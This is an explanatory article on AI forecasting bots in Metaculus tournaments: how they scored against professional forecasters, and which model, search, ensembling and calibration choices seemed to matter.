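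Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. It argues that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered from sports databases or climate records, unlike the new geopolitical situations its clients ask about. It also suspects that some of the AI systems mostly repeat prices from prediction markets. The first objection also applies to Metaculus's tournaments, which include questions about gasoline prices and temperature rankings. The second applies less, because the Pros' forecasts are hidden, though bots may consult markets.

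Bots have also done well against the public in the Metaculus Cup. An AI from the forecasting company Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, while the Summer Cup was still running, the bot laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. People who enter the Cup have very different amounts of time to spend on it, and a bot can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week.

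Metaculus's own simple bots have done less well there. Among people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, they ranked 37th of 51 in Summer 2025 and 23rd of 42 in Fall 2025, and the Spring 2026 result was similar. Metaculus recommends its model leaderboard for tracking models against Pros over time, but the models on it are also simply prompted. A projection of when they will pass the Pros is a poor guide to the best bots, which have much more elaborate scaffolding and may do so sooner.

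In mid-2026, how advanced AI forecasting seemed depended partly on when results were published. In a newsletter covering April and May, Metaculus still reported that Pros had led every season "by a large margin". The latest comparison published by then covered Q2 2025. The Spring tournament had already closed to new forecasts, but its results came out only on 2 September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026).

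In between, Alexander (2026) concluded in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had matched the best human forecasters. The argument rests partly on trading profits. One startup founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, and a trader can profit by being faster than others without forecasting better than a Pro. Still, the Spring results were much closer to Alexander's view than to the newsletter's.

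The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at this kind of forecasting. The results so far are consistent with that, since the bots have not won any of the six seasons. But the prediction would also hold if the bots only ever matched the Pros, so the tournaments will test it only if the bots keep improving. With about 100 shared questions a season, it would probably take several seasons to confirm a bot lead of 2 or 3 points.

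## What the best-scoring bots did

A Metac Bot, Metaculus's simple baseline, makes one search, runs one prompt five times and combines the results. Many other bots use more elaborate versions of these steps, and some also adjust the combined forecast before submitting it.

The Metac Bots' prompt includes a line stating that the question's resolution criteria have not yet been met. Without this line, a bot may mistake an earlier event for the one in the question and forecast close to 100%. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers Spring 2026*, which collects answers from 37 makers, one maker reported losing 90 points this way.

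### What the winners added

The Q4 2024 winner, pgodzinai, used two news sources, ran its model eight times and dropped the most extreme forecasts before combining the rest. It also forecast linked questions together.

A Metac Bot won the Q1 2025 tournament with the standard prompt and OpenAI's o1 model. ManticAI, then a five-person startup, built the best of the other bots. Wilson and Bash report that its system drew on news, Wikipedia and economic data, and that the team tested each change.

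Panshul42, which won in Q2 2025, used separate research reports on the "outside view" (how often similar things have happened) and the "inside view" (the details of this case). For a question about gasoline prices, the first might cover how far prices usually move in a month, and the second what is affecting them now. At first the bot got these reports from ready-made research services. Its maker later replaced them with a six- or seven-step process that searched Google and read the pages it found. After the research, the bot made five forecasts, two with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, two with OpenAI's o4-mini and one with OpenAI's o3.

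GreeneiBot2, the Spring 2026 winner, runs several research processes in parallel. It collects news from AskNews, uses research tools from Perplexity and OpenAI, and has a model read screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve the question. It also checks each forecast against Metaculus's format rules and combines several runs. This description comes from the bot's maker, and Metaculus does not present it as the reason the bot won. The top ten bots that season, seven of them made by hobbyists, averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, too close together to show that the winner's design was better than the tenth's.

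The winning bots' designs can't show which additions helped, because bots that did badly may have had the same ones. Comparisons between Metac Bots that differ in only one respect are better evidence.

### Models and scaffolding

In the first year, a simple bot with a new model was hard to beat. The best of Metaculus's own Metac Bots placed 4th in Q3 2024 with GPT-4o, 6th in Q4 with o1-preview, 1st in Q1 2025 with o1 and 2nd in Q2 with o3. Of the 54 bots from other makers in Q2, only Panshul42 outscored it, by 5,899 points to 5,131, and that lead could have been due to luck. Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than scaffolding.

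TomL2bot was a possible exception. Its maker, who had written the original Metac Bot prompts while working at Metaculus, concentrated on the final prompt and reviewed the bot's reasoning by hand. TomL2bot averaged 9.5 points per question, compared with 4.6 for the Metac Bot that used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the 95% intervals still overlapped.

The simple bots then fell behind. The best one placed 14th of 134 in Fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in Spring 2026. Larger fields explain some of this, but 17 of the 111 bots from other makers beat the best Metac Bot in Spring 2026, up from 1 of 54 in Q2 2025.

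By Fall, 34 of the 39 makers who answered the survey were using a frontier model (one of the most capable available), so the choice of model set fewer of them apart. The top five bots beat their plain equivalents by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimates that new models add about 0.9 points a month, so a gain of 8 points equals about nine months of model progress. These gains probably overstate how much scaffolding helps a typical bot, since the top five of 134 likely benefited from luck as well as skill.

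Newer models may also explain part of the bot makers' lead in Spring, since only the makers could switch models during the season. Nine of the ten highest-ranked survey respondents used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for their final forecasts, but none of the top twelve Metac Bots did.

Newer models don't always score higher, though. In a ranking of the Metac Bots against each other, GPT-5.1 came first in Spring with 11.3 points per question, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 8.6. The older o3, the clear leader in Q2 2025, was still fourth with 8.5. The intervals for all three overlap.

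Letting a model reason for longer seems to help. In Spring, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. GPT-5.1 gained almost 7 points per question, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained between 2 and 3. But all sixteen bots answered the same questions, so an unusual set of questions could have favoured longer reasoning in several pairs at once. In Q2 2025, more reasoning helped o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o3 did worse with it.

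Changes to the prompt have had less consistent effects. Metaculus automatically optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the community prediction. The new prompt produced closer forecasts than the standard one, but it scored 2.8 points per question in the Fall tournament, against 4.7 with the standard prompt. In Spring, however, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh among the Metac Bots, just ahead of the much newer GPT-5.2 at its standard setting.

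### Search

Metaculus has also tested search tools with the model held fixed. In Spring, eleven Metac Bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search set-ups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro did best, averaging 3.5 points per question, followed by AskNews with 3.2. The interval for Sonar Pro ran from −2.0 to 9.0, so the test could easily have missed a difference of several points. In earlier seasons, different search providers scored highest.

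AskNews also scored higher than a bot that did no research, but their intervals overlapped. Research may still have helped, because all the bots answered the same questions, and comparing their scores question by question is a more sensitive test that could reveal a difference the intervals hide. Evidence from outside the tournaments suggests that search matters a great deal. Metaculus cites a live test of another system, the AIA Forecaster, in which removing search made its Brier score 3.6 times as high. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower is better.

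Using several sources may matter more than choosing the right one. In the Fall 2025 survey, the number of sources a bot used had a correlation of 0.42 with its score. Prize winners used an average of 1.75 sources, compared with 1 for non-winners. This is compatible with the provider tests, because two equally good services can each find facts that the other misses.

The correlation may also exist because makers who pay for more sources spend more on everything else. Fall's winners averaged about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for non-winners. In Spring the correlation between sources and score was only 0.19, according to Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, which covers 48 of that season's bots.

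How a bot searches may matter too. In agentic search, the model reads the first results and decides what to look up next. A Metac Bot modified to do this placed 10th in Fall, four places above the best unmodified one. Several makers recommend having the bot open the links in a question's resolution criteria, since ordinary news searches may not find those pages. One maker found that many of their bot's mistakes happened because it didn't have the latest value of the statistic it was forecasting.

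### Combining forecasts

Under the log score, an averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, because the log score penalises large misses so heavily. The best individual forecast can still beat it. Suppose two runs give 60% and 90%, for an average of 75%. If the event happens, the averaged forecast scores −0.29, while the two runs score −0.31 on average. If it doesn't happen, the scores are −1.39 and −1.61. Many bots take the median instead, which isn't guaranteed to match the runs' average score but protects better against a single absurd run.

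In the Q2 2025 survey, bot makers who combined several forecasts scored 1,799 points more than those who didn't (95% interval 1,017 to 2,582), after Metaculus adjusted for missed questions. That is about 5 points per question over the season's 348 questions. But only 19 makers completed the survey, and those who combined forecasts may have done other things better. One of them reported that five runs of the small model o4-mini easily beat a single run of o1, the previous season's winning model.

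By Fall 2025, 86% of prize winners combined forecasts. In Spring, the correlation between combining forecasts and score was slightly negative (−0.19). This is hard to interpret because, if nearly everyone combined forecasts by then, the figure depends on the few who didn't.

Metaculus also tested how many bots are worth combining, by scoring teams of different sizes against the Pros. In Spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2. A team of four scored highest, but the differences among teams of up to ten were well within the noise.

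Similar mistakes probably explain why the benefit levels off so quickly. If *n* equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ, then

error variance of the average / error variance of one forecast = ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

If forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging two forecasts reduces the variance by 10%, averaging ten reduces it by 18%, and no number of forecasts can reduce it by more than 20%. Bots that use the same few models and news services are likely to have strongly correlated errors. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in Spring, included xAI's model Grok because its errors had a low correlation with those of the other models.

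Larger teams did clearly worse. In Summer 2026, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. On binary questions the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, so the best ten of 274 bots have little influence on it. If the top ten forecast 90% and most of the others forecast about 70%, the large team would score about 25 points less than the top ten when the event happens.

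The median largely cancels out the weaker bots' random errors, but it is still wrong if many bots miss the same news story or rely on the same outdated model. Nearly all the Metac Bots, for example, share a prompt. On numeric questions, the team averages its members' curves, so weak bots also add probability to values that the best bots have good reason to rule out.

### Capping and recalibration

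Some bots limit how extreme their forecasts can be. Suppose a bot forecasts 99% and its maker caps that at 95%. The cap lowers the bot's score by 4 points if the event happens and raises it by 161 if it doesn't, so it improves the average score if more than about 2.5% of the bot's 99% forecasts are wrong. A well-calibrated bot would be wrong on only 1% of them, and the cap would lower its score by an average of about 2.5 points per question. Capping is therefore useful for bots that sometimes misread a question or rely on old news.

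Among prize winners in Fall 2025, capping correlated more strongly with score (0.48) than any other practice Metaculus looked at. In Spring the correlation was −0.03. The benefit may have disappeared as bots made fewer confident mistakes, or the Fall result may have been luck.

Recalibration adjusts every forecast by a formula fitted to past results. The usual method, Platt scaling, uses the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

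new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

The constant *b* shifts all forecasts towards Yes or No, and *a* makes them more or less extreme. With *b* = 0, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1) if *a* = 1.5, and 67% (2 to 1) if *a* = 0.5.

Metaculus applied this correction to bots' forecasts from Q1 and Q2 2025, and their Brier scores improved by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple choice. Both gains were statistically significant but small. For comparison, always answering 50% on a binary question scores 0.25. The gains also depend on bots continuing to make the same kind of error. The bot team seemed underconfident in Q3 2024 but not in Q4, so a correction fitted to Q3 could have made its Q4 forecasts worse.

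Bot makers disagree about extremizing, which means pushing forecasts away from 50%. Some abandoned it because it seemed to hurt, while another found that adjusting the model's answers afterwards worked well. In the Spring survey, extremizing had a correlation of −0.30 with score, which is close to the usual threshold for significance before correcting for the number of tests.

### Surveys and makers' advice

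Metaculus tested 33 features of bots and their makers in the Spring survey, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Four passed the usual 5% threshold before the correction, but one or two would be expected to pass by chance if none of the features mattered. The strongest result was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast, which had a correlation of 0.42. Its p-value was 0.007 before the correction and 0.238 after it.

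Some of these practices may still help, because the survey was too small to detect most effects. Metaculus calculated the correlations from at most 42 bots, so a single practice would have needed a correlation of about 0.47 to pass the corrected test. Also, 30 of the 48 makers in the sample had won prizes, so it may have included too few bad bots to show much about what separates them from good ones.

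Comparing seasons helps to show which results last:

| Practice | Correlation with score in earlier seasons | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of research sources | 0.42 (Fall 2025) | 0.19 |
| Capping forecasts | 0.48 (Fall 2025, winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating how often similar events happen | 0.38 (Fall 2025, winners only) | 0.02 |
| Testing against the community prediction | −0.32 (Fall 2025, winners only) | 0.17 |
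| Model calls per question | 0.40 (Q2 2025) | 0.20 |
| Hours spent on development | 0.20 (Q2 2025), 0.08 (Fall 2025) | 0.32 |

Metaculus measured scores differently and included different bots from season to season, so small changes mean little. But most of the stronger correlations shrank or vanished, as often happens with the most striking results picked from a long list. The correlations for the number of sources and the number of model calls were the most consistent, though both were weak in Spring.

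The survey questions can also be ambiguous. In Q2 2025 the practice with the largest advantage, 2,216 points, was testing a bot on custom questions. Metaculus meant questions bot makers had written themselves, but at least one maker seems to have ticked the box for testing on existing Metaculus questions.

Makers' advice is less systematic but includes details missing from the correlations. Many of the 37 makers in Metaculus's Spring collection considered research the main bottleneck, and several regretted making their bots more complicated. One had placed 20th in Fall with a simple bot, then added extremizing, broader searches, blending with the community prediction and a rule against forecasting when research was thin. The bot dropped to about 63rd. The maker blamed the untested complexity, but changed so much at once that it's hard to tell which changes lowered the bot's rank. The rule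 probably made the bot miss questions, and the competition had also grown.

Another bot maker started by giving language models 13 roles, including a proponent, an opponent and several analysts. The maker then replaced these with two models, weighted 70% and 30%, which made the bot cheaper and simpler, and its results improved from Fall to Spring. The maker thought upgrading from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 had helped more than any change to the prompts.

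Some of the advice conflicts with the survey. One bot maker called starting from the historical frequency of similar events "the single biggest lever", yet that practice had almost no correlation with score in Spring. The advice could still be right if many bots calculate these frequencies badly. Another maker blamed a poor season on switching to Claude Opus 4.6, which seemed overconfident, but bots using that model scored slightly better than average.

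Reliability also matters. One maker added an expensive model that used up the daily budget in about four questions, after which the bot answered 50% to everything. Another bot, nostreambot, lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error, and about 150 by missing ten questions. For comparison, GreeneiBot2 won the Spring tournament by 149 points.
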